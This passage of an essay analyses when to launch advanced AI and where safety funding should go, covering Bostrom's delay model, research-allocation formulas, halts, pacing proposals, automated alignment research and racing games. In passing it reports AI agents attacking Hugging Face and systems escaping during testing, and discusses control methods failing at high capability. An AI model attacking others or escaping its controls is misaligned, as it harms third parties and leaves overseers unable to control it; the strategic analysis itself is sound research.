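Life expectancy can also be the same for two very different disasters. A LessWrong commenter imagined an offer to kill 97% of people for certain and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is worth the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would find the first offer monstrous. The commenter argued that anyone who cares about the future at all should think the second is even worse, because the first leaves survivors who can have descendants.

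Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected numbers are equal. People who care about equality might also object to an outcome in which a few live for centuries and everyone else dies.

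These are good reasons to think the first offer is worse than we would think from the expected numbers alone, so horror at the killing doesn't settle whether to launch. But they don't answer the commenter's point about extinction, and neither do the later models. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the basic formula favours launching while the risk is still 32%, and it counts no extra loss from there being nobody left afterwards.

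### Would the launch date keep moving?

Another commenter worried that using the model would lead to endless delay. Suppose the best delay under the model is three years. A year later, the people then alive still have an average of 40 years left, so wouldn't the best delay be three years again?

In the basic model, recalculating the wait later doesn't change the planned launch date, because the launch risk has fallen in the meantime. After s years, the formula gives a remaining wait of t* − s. In the example with a wait of 9.4 years, the risk is about 30% after five years, and putting 30% into the formula gives a further wait of 4.4 years. A constant discount rate doesn't change this.

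The objection has some force against the risk-averse version. With a 50% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, that version gives a wait of 1.9 years, even though the risk is still 49.9% at the end. People wait mainly because they are reluctant to gamble with their next couple of years. If they repeat the calculation after the wait, counting only the years ahead of them, they get almost the same answer. To avoid postponing again, they would have to count the years they had lived since the first calculation, or commit to the original date.

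Bostrom mentions two other ways a launch could be postponed indefinitely. One is a kind of impatience that gives very heavy weight to the immediate future, like that of a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in a minute. The other is that the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to prefer waiting a few decades. After those decades, a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single country or international body controlled the decision.

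Safety research could also disappoint. If the risk were still 50% after five years, the formula would again give a wait of 9.4 years, as long as people still expected progress of 10% a year. But they should lower that expectation, and if they came to believe that no progress was possible, the best choice under the basic model would be to launch at once. This result is uncomfortable because failed safety research is normally a reason for more caution. It follows from valuing even a small chance of a very long life above any number of ordinary lives.

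### Longer lives without superintelligence

Delay would do much less harm if medicine could slow ageing without advanced AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now. In one of his pause scenarios, with a 50% launch risk and a 3% discount rate, an immediate fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause is almost 15 years.

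A commenter objected that the paper calculates what a breakthrough in ageing research would change but never estimates how likely one is. This gap matters because a young person's best choice depends on whether ageing research might succeed within 40 or 50 years. Others proposed preserving the brains of people who die during a delay, through cryonics or other methods. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer. But he said longevity research had been slow so far, and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation even though it might already work.

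### The case against delay

One reader defended the paper more forcefully than Bostrom did, arguing that slowing AI would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying cures for the diseases that will kill them. Arguments for delay based on future generations involve more than 10²³ possible people, which makes the interests of everyone alive now negligible by comparison. The reader thought no moral view with that implication deserved to be taken seriously.

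An opponent answered that a delayed cure is a lost benefit, not a harm, since we would blame a factory whose pollution caused a cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The defender replied that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. This comparison is fair if the operation is otherwise safe, but it is less convincing if the surgeon's method might also kill everyone else in the hospital, which is why people want to stop it.

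The defender accepted that the argument depends largely on the risk being low, and Bostrom's formula shows how low it would have to be. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, an immediate launch is best for people alive now only when the risk is already below 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, the limit is 3.4%. So even someone who gives no weight to future generations should want a delay if the risk is high and researchers are making good progress in reducing it.

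## Where extra research effort should go

The best launch date depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk, which depends partly on how many people do the work and how much computing power they have. Anyone with money or time to contribute has to decide which of the two steps to put it into.

### What a percentage point is worth

J = pq, where p is P(C) and q is P(A|C). A small gain in p raises J by q times the gain, and a small gain in q raises J by p times the gain, so the same gain raises J more when it is made on the smaller factor. For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, adding one percentage point to p raises J by 0.4 of a point, while adding one to q raises J by 0.8 of a point.

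Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) applies the same rule to the chance that humanity survives this century and how good the future will be if it does. With illustrative values of 80% and 10%, adding a percentage point to the second factor is worth eight times as much as adding one to the first. Forethought prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in each factor's shortfall from 100%. Removing a hundredth of the 90% shortfall adds 0.9 points to the second factor, while removing a hundredth of the 20% shortfall adds 0.2 points to the first. This comparison raises the ratio from 8 to 36, even though the estimates are the same.

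Neither ratio includes the cost of a point. If raising q by a point costs three times as much as raising p by a point, spending the money on p raises J more, even though q is smaller.

The effort needed to raise either factor by a point depends partly on how crowded that kind of research already is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If each doubling of the computing power in either kind of research adds the same number of points to its factor, a small extra amount adds ten times as many points in safety as in capability, because it is a ten times larger proportional increase. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.4, adding it to safety research raises J twenty times as much as adding it to capability research. If the two probabilities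 were swapped, it would still raise J five times as much, so crowding can easily matter more than which factor is smaller.

A field may also be neglected because progress in it is difficult, as Forethought acknowledges. But there is another explanation for the neglect of safety research. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and produces knowledge that other companies can use. A company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, so companies probably do too little of it even where it would work well, which is the usual argument for public grants.

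The value of raising p by a point also depends on which futures the extra capability work changes. In the earlier example of the easy and hard worlds, P(A|C) was 0.65. Without an extra project, somebody builds the system in 90% of easy-world futures and 30% of hard-world ones. If the project adds a system in the same small share of each world's remaining futures, seven eighths of the added systems are in the hard world, and only 28% of all the added systems are aligned. Raising p by a point then adds 0.28 points to J instead of 0.65. In the example of the race and calm worlds, it adds 0.73 points instead of 0.35, because most of the added systems are in the calm world.

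### When more capability makes things worse

So far a world without the system has counted for nothing. Give the aligned outcome a value of 1, the misaligned one 0 and a world without the system n. The expected value is then

V = pq + (1 − p)n = n + p(q − n)

Each point added to q still raises the expected value by p points, but each point added to p now raises it by q − n points, so more capability helps only if q is greater than n. Suppose q is 0.4 and n is 0.5. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts J from 0.32 to 0.36 but lowers the expected value from 0.42 to 0.41, because building advanced AI is worth 0.4 on average and not building it is worth 0.5.

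People who think humanity is in serious trouble without advanced AI, as I. J. Good did, think n is low. People who consider only those alive today tend to think so too. In Bostrom's simplest model, n is 40 years of life divided by 1,400, or about 0.03. More capability then helps whenever q is above 3%, which is equivalent to his 97% risk threshold.

Those who also count future generations can think n is high, because people could try again later. If humanity has a 90% chance of lasting until a later attempt, and that attempt has a 70% chance of success, n is about 0.63, minus the value lost to the delay, which is tiny for anyone who expects a very long future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that standing still is dangerous too, which would lower n by making humanity less likely to last until that attempt.

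Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks stopping AI development would be both infeasible and undesirable. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is that people would miss the benefits, above all in medicine, which is a claim that n is low. Another is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That has little to do with n, because if somebody else builds the system anyway, stopping doesn't produce a world without it, and the comparison is between the builders' values of q.

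Two people who agree about n can also disagree about whether a higher chance of building the system is good, because their estimates of q differ. Carlsmith's original figures imply a q of roughly 0.9, and Soares's figures for the three-stage version imply about 0.1. If both set n at 0.5, Carlsmith should want to raise the chance that somebody builds the system, and Soares should want to lower it.

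The rule assumes that capability work leaves q unchanged, which is doubtful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives researchers less time with the systems at each level of capability, so they make less safety progress before the next level arrives. If q is 0.6 and n is 0.5, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.01 to the expected value, but a fall in q of just over one percentage point would cancel that gain. So general capability work is a good use of extra effort only if q is well above n.

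### A problem of unknown difficulty

To compare safety work with anything else, a funder needs to know how much more of it is needed to solve the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate this when nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that a problem stays unsolved until people have put in some amount of work, D, and that D is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lower and an upper limit on a logarithmic scale.

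Suppose alignment needs between a thousand and a million researcher-years. (These limits are invented.) An even spread on a log scale gives the same one in three chance to each of the ranges 1,000–10,000, 10,000–100,000 and 100,000–1,000,000. If researchers have put in 10,000 researcher-years without success, they can rule out the first range. The chance that the next doubling, to 20,000, succeeds is

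ln 2 / ln(1,000,000/10,000) = 0.693/4.605 = 15%

The doubling after that has the same 15% chance of solving the problem, as seen from today, but takes 20,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000, so each researcher-year is half as likely to solve it. At the start of the first doubling, one extra researcher-year has about a one in 46,000 chance of solving the problem.

The 15% estimate depends on the upper limit, which is a guess. The estimate would be 30% with a limit of 100,000 researcher-years and 10% with a limit of ten million. The problem may also be impossible to solve. If researchers gave that a 20% chance before they started, they should now raise it to 27%, which lowers the chance that the next doubling succeeds from 15% to 11%.

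Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. However much work has failed so far, doubling the total has the same chance of success. That chance depends on a parameter that is hard to judge by intuition, so he thinks an upper limit may be easier to estimate. In both models, an extra unit of work is worth less the more work people have already done.

The even spread can be badly wrong when people know something about the problem. If a solution needs 1,000 units of routine work as well as an unknown insight, nobody will solve the problem before the thousandth unit. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, a lot of the probability falls at that point. Researchers can also often tell that a solution is far off. Cotton-Barratt's example is fusion power, where an extra $100 today will plainly not solve the problem today.

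Two of the model's assumptions fit alignment especially poorly. Partial progress may reduce the risk even if the full problem remains unsolved, but the model assumes that work achieves nothing until it reaches D. The model also assumes that researchers can recognise success. If a flawed method looks convincing, they may mistake it for the solution and stop, and the formula doesn't include that danger.

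### Why effort matters most at middling difficulty

Suppose researchers will have put 40,000 researcher-years into alignment by the time somebody launches the system, and a funder can add 20,000 more. The addition changes the outcome only if solving alignment takes between 40,000 and 60,000 researcher-years. If it takes less, researchers would have solved it anyway, and if it takes more, they still fail. Given that the first 10,000 researcher-years haven't produced a solution, the addition raises q from 30% to 39%.

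If the launch comes sooner, when researchers would otherwise have put in only 20,000, the same addition raises q from 15% to 30%. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) pointed out in a technical report that when people need a solution early, they have less time to work on it, so an extra unit of work is worth more. This is a reason to prepare more for an early deadline than its probability alone would justify, although extra people help less in a short time if much of the work has to be done in sequence.

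Anthropic organised its research plans around the same idea in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques were already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was possible but a substantial scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem was essentially unsolvable. Anthropic expected safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, research would be used to collect evidence of the danger and persuade institutions to prevent development.

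By November 2026 Anthropic had added a deliberate slowdown to its strategy. Amodei still calls that strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He says this works best for the leading company but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he now thinks developers must slow down enough to get through the current period safely. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research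 future ones.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Even such a short lead could be valuable if AI systems do most of the research and people can check it, but it would achieve very little if the work has to go at human speed.

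thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they go well beyond that. Focusing on worlds of middling difficulty is reasonable for a safety project that does no harm elsewhere. It is a weaker defence of a plan that also speeds up capability, because in a hard world that plan brings the disaster closer.

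### Changing the direction of research

Differential progress means speeding up safety work relative to capability work, whatever the overall pace. Moving engineers from training models to safety research speeds up safety work and slows capability work. AI that automates research might not produce differential progress, because it could speed up both kinds of work, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes.

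Gan asks whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability researchers. If it comes from customers, each new capability still arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability researchers, safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and people spend longer exposed to the systems they already have. Gan therefore separates the danger that accumulates every month at a given level of capability from the danger of each step up in capability. Slowing down increases the first and doesn't change the second, while safety knowledge reduces both.

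In one of Gan's scenarios, a company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Moving computing power from customers to safety work, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early safety work helps more because it reduces all the risk that follows. Slowing capability research as well would lower either figure by less than one percentage point.

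That comparison depends on how much the company already spends on research. In Gan's model, capability research becomes the better source to draw on once it uses more than 64% of computing power, because the same cut then causes less delay. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan describes the risk figures as the results of a scenario built on people's judgements, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting what a policy would achieve.

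### Safety work that speeds up capability

Some safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in the field often debated whether this "really" was safety research, given its commercial value. The company thought it was, because later safety techniques built on it. It also argued that researchers need access to large models because some safety problems appear only in them. But it said that a company building such models for safety reasons could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

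A simple test is to compare the safety work a project adds with the safety work lost if it brings the launch forward. Suppose researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work so far and will do 3,000 a year until a launch in ten years, for a total of 40,000. A project that adds the equivalent of 5,000 researcher-years but brings the launch forward by a year loses 3,000, for a net gain of 2,000. If it brings the launch forward by two years, it loses 6,000 and does more harm than good. The gain and loss are equal if it brings the launch forward by 20 months.

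Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, turns this comparison into a threshold. He proposes an organisation that would arrange deals in which AI companies share computing power, data and ideas. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others, in this case the extra risk from the faster progress that each deal causes.

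The alignment fund has to buy enough safety before competition pushes the leading company to launch. If a share ρ of the money leaks into capability, a large enough fund can win this race only when ρ is below

ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ)

where

- τ is how long companies spend on safety research before a launch;
- Γ is how far the leading company is from launching, on a log scale;
- α is how much each unit of money speeds up safety learning;
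- L\* is how much safety learning is still needed;
- κ is how much each unit of leaked money speeds up capability.

As an invented example, suppose τ is 2, Γ is 1.5, L\* is 3, and α and κ are equal. The leakage threshold is then 50%. With 25% leakage, the fund needs twice as much money as it would with none, and with 40% it needs five times as much. At 50% or more, no amount is enough. If leaked money did twice as much for capability, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

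But this result relies on a shortcut, which Kapelko calls "myopic", that treats today's rate of safety learning as if researchers had always learned that fast. When the model instead adds up what they have learned over time, a hundredfold increase in funding makes safety arrive only ten times sooner, while the leaked money speeds up capability in proportion to the funding. The next table uses the same invented values with 10% leakage, far below the supposed threshold. Without the fund, the leading company would launch in 15 years.

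| Funding a year (invented units) | Time until there is enough safety | Time until launch | Is safety first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8 years | 14.9 years | No |
| 100 | 2.6 years | 7.5 years | Yes |
| 1,600 | 7.7 months | 10.6 months | Yes |
| 6,400 | 3.9 months | 2.8 months | No |

In these units, α and κ are both 0.01. The fund fails if it is too small or too large. Kapelko shows that in this stricter version, enough extra funding backfires whenever leakage is above zero. A fund could therefore stay below the threshold and still make things worse.

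The threshold also requires that deals keep coming at some minimum rate, that the fee and the effectiveness of safety spending stay fixed, and that the money is split between safety and capability in constant proportions. The winner of the race must gain more than the company that comes second, and companies must decide when to launch by comparing immediate payoffs, ignoring what they might gain by waiting while safety improves. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the formula.

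Leakage is hard to measure. Kapelko suggests using the correlation between a project's results and a general measure of capability based on many benchmarks, then funding only projects whose correlation is below a set limit. But ρ in the formula is a share of the money, and a correlation of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of a grant speeds up capability. A safety benchmark can rise with capability simply because better models do better on most tests.

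Kapelko argues that even with poor measurement the fund would be no worse than today's safety funding, which nobody consistently screens for leakage into capabilities. His argument leaves out the deals that pay for the fund, which make the companies more capable. If the fund's money works no better than existing grants, it might not make up for that speed-up. But his advice on choosing projects doesn't depend on the deals. A small fund that picks projects with little leakage can do good where a large, careless one does harm, so a funder should check how much a project advances capabilities before expanding it.

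## Strategies for the order of the two steps

A fund like Kapelko's accepts that safety and capability are in a race and tries to help safety win. Governments and AI companies can also try to change the order of the two steps, or who takes them. They could finish alignment before anyone builds the system, slow development as the system nears completion, use capable AI to do the alignment work, or try to make sure a careful developer builds it first.

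### Halting until alignment is solved

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known case for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, no matter who builds it. They want a treaty under which governments would keep powerful AI chips in monitored places, forbid anyone to run more than a few of them unsupervised, and ban publishing research on more efficient AI. Members would have to be ready to use force against a data centre that broke the rules.

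A halt lowers P(C) for every date it covers. If P(A|C) is about 0.1, as Soares estimates, a halt is an improvement for anyone who values a world without the system more than a tenth as much as an aligned outcome, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. Whether a halt also raises P(A|C) depends on how long it lasts, how well safety research goes without new systems to study, and how fast capability advances afterwards.

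The earlier model with constant yearly rates can show how much these things matter. Alignment takes 20 years on average and capability takes 10, but capability work stops during the halt. (The figures are invented.)

| Length of halt | Safety work during the halt | Capability work afterwards | Chance that the method is ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | – | Normal speed | 33% |
| 20 years | Normal speed | Normal speed | 75% |
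| 20 years | Half speed | Normal speed | 60% |
| 5 years | Half speed | Normal speed | 41% |
| 5 years | Half speed | Double speed | 29% |

The last row shows the case Bostrom warned about, in which AI advances suddenly after a ban. The chance of success is then lower than with no halt, so this strategy risks doing harm if people can't sustain the halt.

The "half speed" rows stand for the objection that researchers can't do much safety work without the real system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight, which weakens the objection considerably. Researchers could study these models during a halt on training new ones, but they still couldn't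 see problems that appear only in stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think those are the problems that would kill everyone.

**Enforcement** is harder. *Against racing to AGI* examines a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to restrain AI development through threats instead of a treaty. States would sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, first covertly, then with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. If AI projects became good at resisting sabotage and hacking, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there. The deterrent also works only if every important government believes in it. A treaty with agreed inspections would be less likely to start a war, but inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. There are also few concrete proposals for punishing a major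 power that cheats.

Large clusters of chips are fairly easy to find, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict research as well as hardware, and restrictions on research are much harder to verify and more unpleasant to live under. If these restrictions did last, the temporary ban could become permanent, which would reduce J to zero.

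In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building AI first is an objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, but not to a pause that covers everybody. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause like that. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

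### Slowing down near the frontier

A milder strategy is to let development continue but reach the most dangerous levels later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed within a given jurisdiction, which could be one country or the whole world. This strategy aims to raise P(A|C) without greatly changing the chance that somebody eventually builds the system.

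The case for a late delay depends on the assumption that a modest amount of time helps a lot if it comes late enough. Bostrom makes the same assumption in arguing for a late pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment. In the constant-rate model, a two-year pause raises the chance of success from 33% to 40%. If safety research goes three times as fast during the pause because the models are more informative, the chance rises to 51%, slightly more than a five-year pause achieves at the normal rate. However, nobody has shown that the real speedup would be close to threefold.

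Several developers paused some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. By November it had added the training delay of at least six weeks described earlier.

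Governments caused some of the year's delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models, so they are only weak evidence that governments can slow the research that produces such models.

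Pacing is still mostly a proposal. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* both note.

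Amodei's September essay went further and set out three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that outsiders can check how models are trained as well as how they behave.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
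3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human researchers. By early December, thezvi thought the companies were doing useful things but had not granted the access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This lack of access is a serious weakness because the other two steps need someone who can confirm that a company has slowed down.

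Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people at the leading companies think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic had already changed its rules for this reason. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The later six-week delay suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage anyway. But a company can abandon a voluntary delay more easily than one it is obligated to others to keep.

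*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes stronger arrangements. In its weakest version, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, which is roughly what happened in 2026. In stronger versions, developers agree in advance on what will trigger a pause, or one auditor tests all their models and they all pause if any model fails. In the strongest version, the law requires the tests and the pause. An agreement that binds everyone removes much of the disadvantage of stopping first.

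Governments have given little sign that they will supply one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. This suspicion is easy to understand, since Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions may give the United States more time for safety work, but they make the third step harder. The two countries have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

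A slowdown could also cover the wrong activity. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but expected research to continue at its usual speed while companies held back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would help against misuse by customers, but it would do much less about systems that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, or that companies use privately to build their successors.

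### Using capable AI to align more capable AI

Time is more valuable if AI can do a large part of the safety work. *Against racing to AGI* describes a simple model of this from Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer's *safety range* is the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely. Its *capability frontier* is the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the safety range is above the frontier. The developer uses risk evaluation to find out where the two are. *Capability restraint* is the ability to stop or steer when the frontier is about to pass the safety range.

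Suppose the frontier is at 10 and the safety range at 12, on an invented scale. Without help from AI, the frontier rises by 4 a year and the safety range by 2.

| Effect of AI on research | Frontier rises by | Safety range rises by | Frontier catches up | Level at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 4 a year | 2 a year | After 1 year | 14 |
| Doubles the speed of both | 8 a year | 4 a year | After 6 months | 14 |
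| Doubles capability, triples safety | 8 a year | 6 a year | After 1 year | 18 |
| Doubles capability, quadruples safety | 8 a year | 8 a year | Never | – |

If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability work, the developer reaches the same dangerous level in half the time. This strategy therefore helps by itself only if AI helps safety more than capability. A developer could also keep the original margin without using AI to do research, by letting the frontier rise only 2 a year. Using AI for research raises P(A|C) if the safety range gains more than the frontier, but it can also raise P(C).

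*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study of ten known failures, is the most direct evidence that AI can extend the safety range. But extending it to a new kind of system also requires finding failures nobody has described yet, which the study didn't test. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast. If the whole frontier moves at that pace, safety work has to go at least twice as fast just to keep the crossing at the same level.

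Using AI to do alignment research may also be circular, because developers seem to need a trustworthy AI researcher before they can produce trustworthy AI. Large companies have nevertheless planned on this approach. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year. In its safety plan, Google DeepMind expects AI to improve human oversight and perhaps eventually replace it.

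The usual reply is that the first AI used for alignment research doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. It only has to help align a slightly more capable system, which then helps align the next. Meanwhile, people can restrict what it does, check its results and throw away the bad ones. This avoids the problem of needing an aligned AI to align AI, as long as people can check the work well enough at every stage.

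Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are five handovers from one generation to the next, and each has a 10% chance of introducing a serious flaw. If nobody catches any flaws, the chance of getting through all five safely is 59%. If independent checks catch and repair 80% of flaws, the chance is 90%. If the checkers are AI systems with the same blind spots as the researchers and catch only 20%, it is 66%. The reply to the circularity worry is therefore much stronger for work that people can test directly than for the "fuzzy" tasks described earlier, where a convincing mistake might pass every check.

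Restraint matters here too. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, which achieves little if nobody can stop when it is. Methods for controlling untrustworthy AI also work only up to some level of capability. A company that hands its alignment research to AI while racing its competitors may learn that frontier systems have become too capable for these methods to control, and carry on regardless.

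### Racing so that a careful developer leads

Some people think restraint is unrealistic and conclude that the most careful developer should try to build the system first. If somebody will build it anyway, this strategy hardly changes whether it is built. The aim is to raise P(A|C) by changing who builds it. The strategy also appeals to people who worry less about alignment than about an authoritarian government controlling the system.

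Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer's system would have a 40% chance of being aligned and a careful developer's would have a 60% chance. If the careful developer enters the race and has an even chance of winning, P(A|C) rises from 40% to 50%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and lowers both systems' chances of being aligned by ten percentage points, P(A|C) falls back to 40% and people have less time to prepare. The case for entering depends on the careful developer being much more careful than its rivals, and on those rivals not speeding up much in response.

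*Against racing to AGI* considers the national version of the argument, in which a country should race out of self-interest. Racing makes sense on this view if AGI is feasible soon, if it gives whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else, if it matters a great deal who that is, and if rivals are racing too. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs as its argument proceeds:

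| What the two countries do | Payoffs to a supporter of racing | Payoffs after the paper's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last column, it does better by doing the same as its rival, which game theorists call a stag hunt. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in three, although the paper says that only the order of the payoffs matters.

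The payoff for mutual racing falls because racing increases several dangers. Besides misalignment, the paper lists misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that society can't absorb, and a gradual loss of power to AI systems that each do what their users ask. Better alignment wouldn't prevent most of these. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by helping one side find the other's submarines.

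Winning alone is less valuable because the winner might not dominate anyone. Dominance may require a large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the model or attacking the data centre. According to the paper, leading companies meet only the second or third of five levels of security against theft. A very fast intelligence explosion might create a big enough lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of the system.

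Those two reductions aren't enough to make holding back the better choice. With payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 1 for racing together, racing is never worse and sometimes better. The conclusion depends on the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to represent the benefits of cooperation. The paper supports this change with examples of Cold War cooperation and possible methods of verification. The main gap in this otherwise strong argument is that the paper doesn't estimate how likely such cooperation is.

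### The "suicide region"

Rivals may launch early even when both expect to regret it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that could each launch AGI. The chance π that a launched system is aligned rises with the time τ that researchers have spent on safety:

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here λ is the speed of safety learning. With no research, π is zero. If λ is 0.1 a year, π reaches 50% after about seven years of research and 75% after about fourteen, so each year adds less to π than the one before.

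When one country launches, the payoffs are

- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of aligned AGI, S is the share of it that the follower gets, D is the loss that each country suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of launching. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because staying out of the launch protects nobody. When a country compares leading with following, this term cancels out. The country prefers to lead whenever V is more than

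I / [(1 − 2S)π]

and D doesn't appear in this threshold. But launching is worth more than nothing only when V is more than

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the values between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A country in this region expects to lose by launching, but to lose even more if its rival launches.

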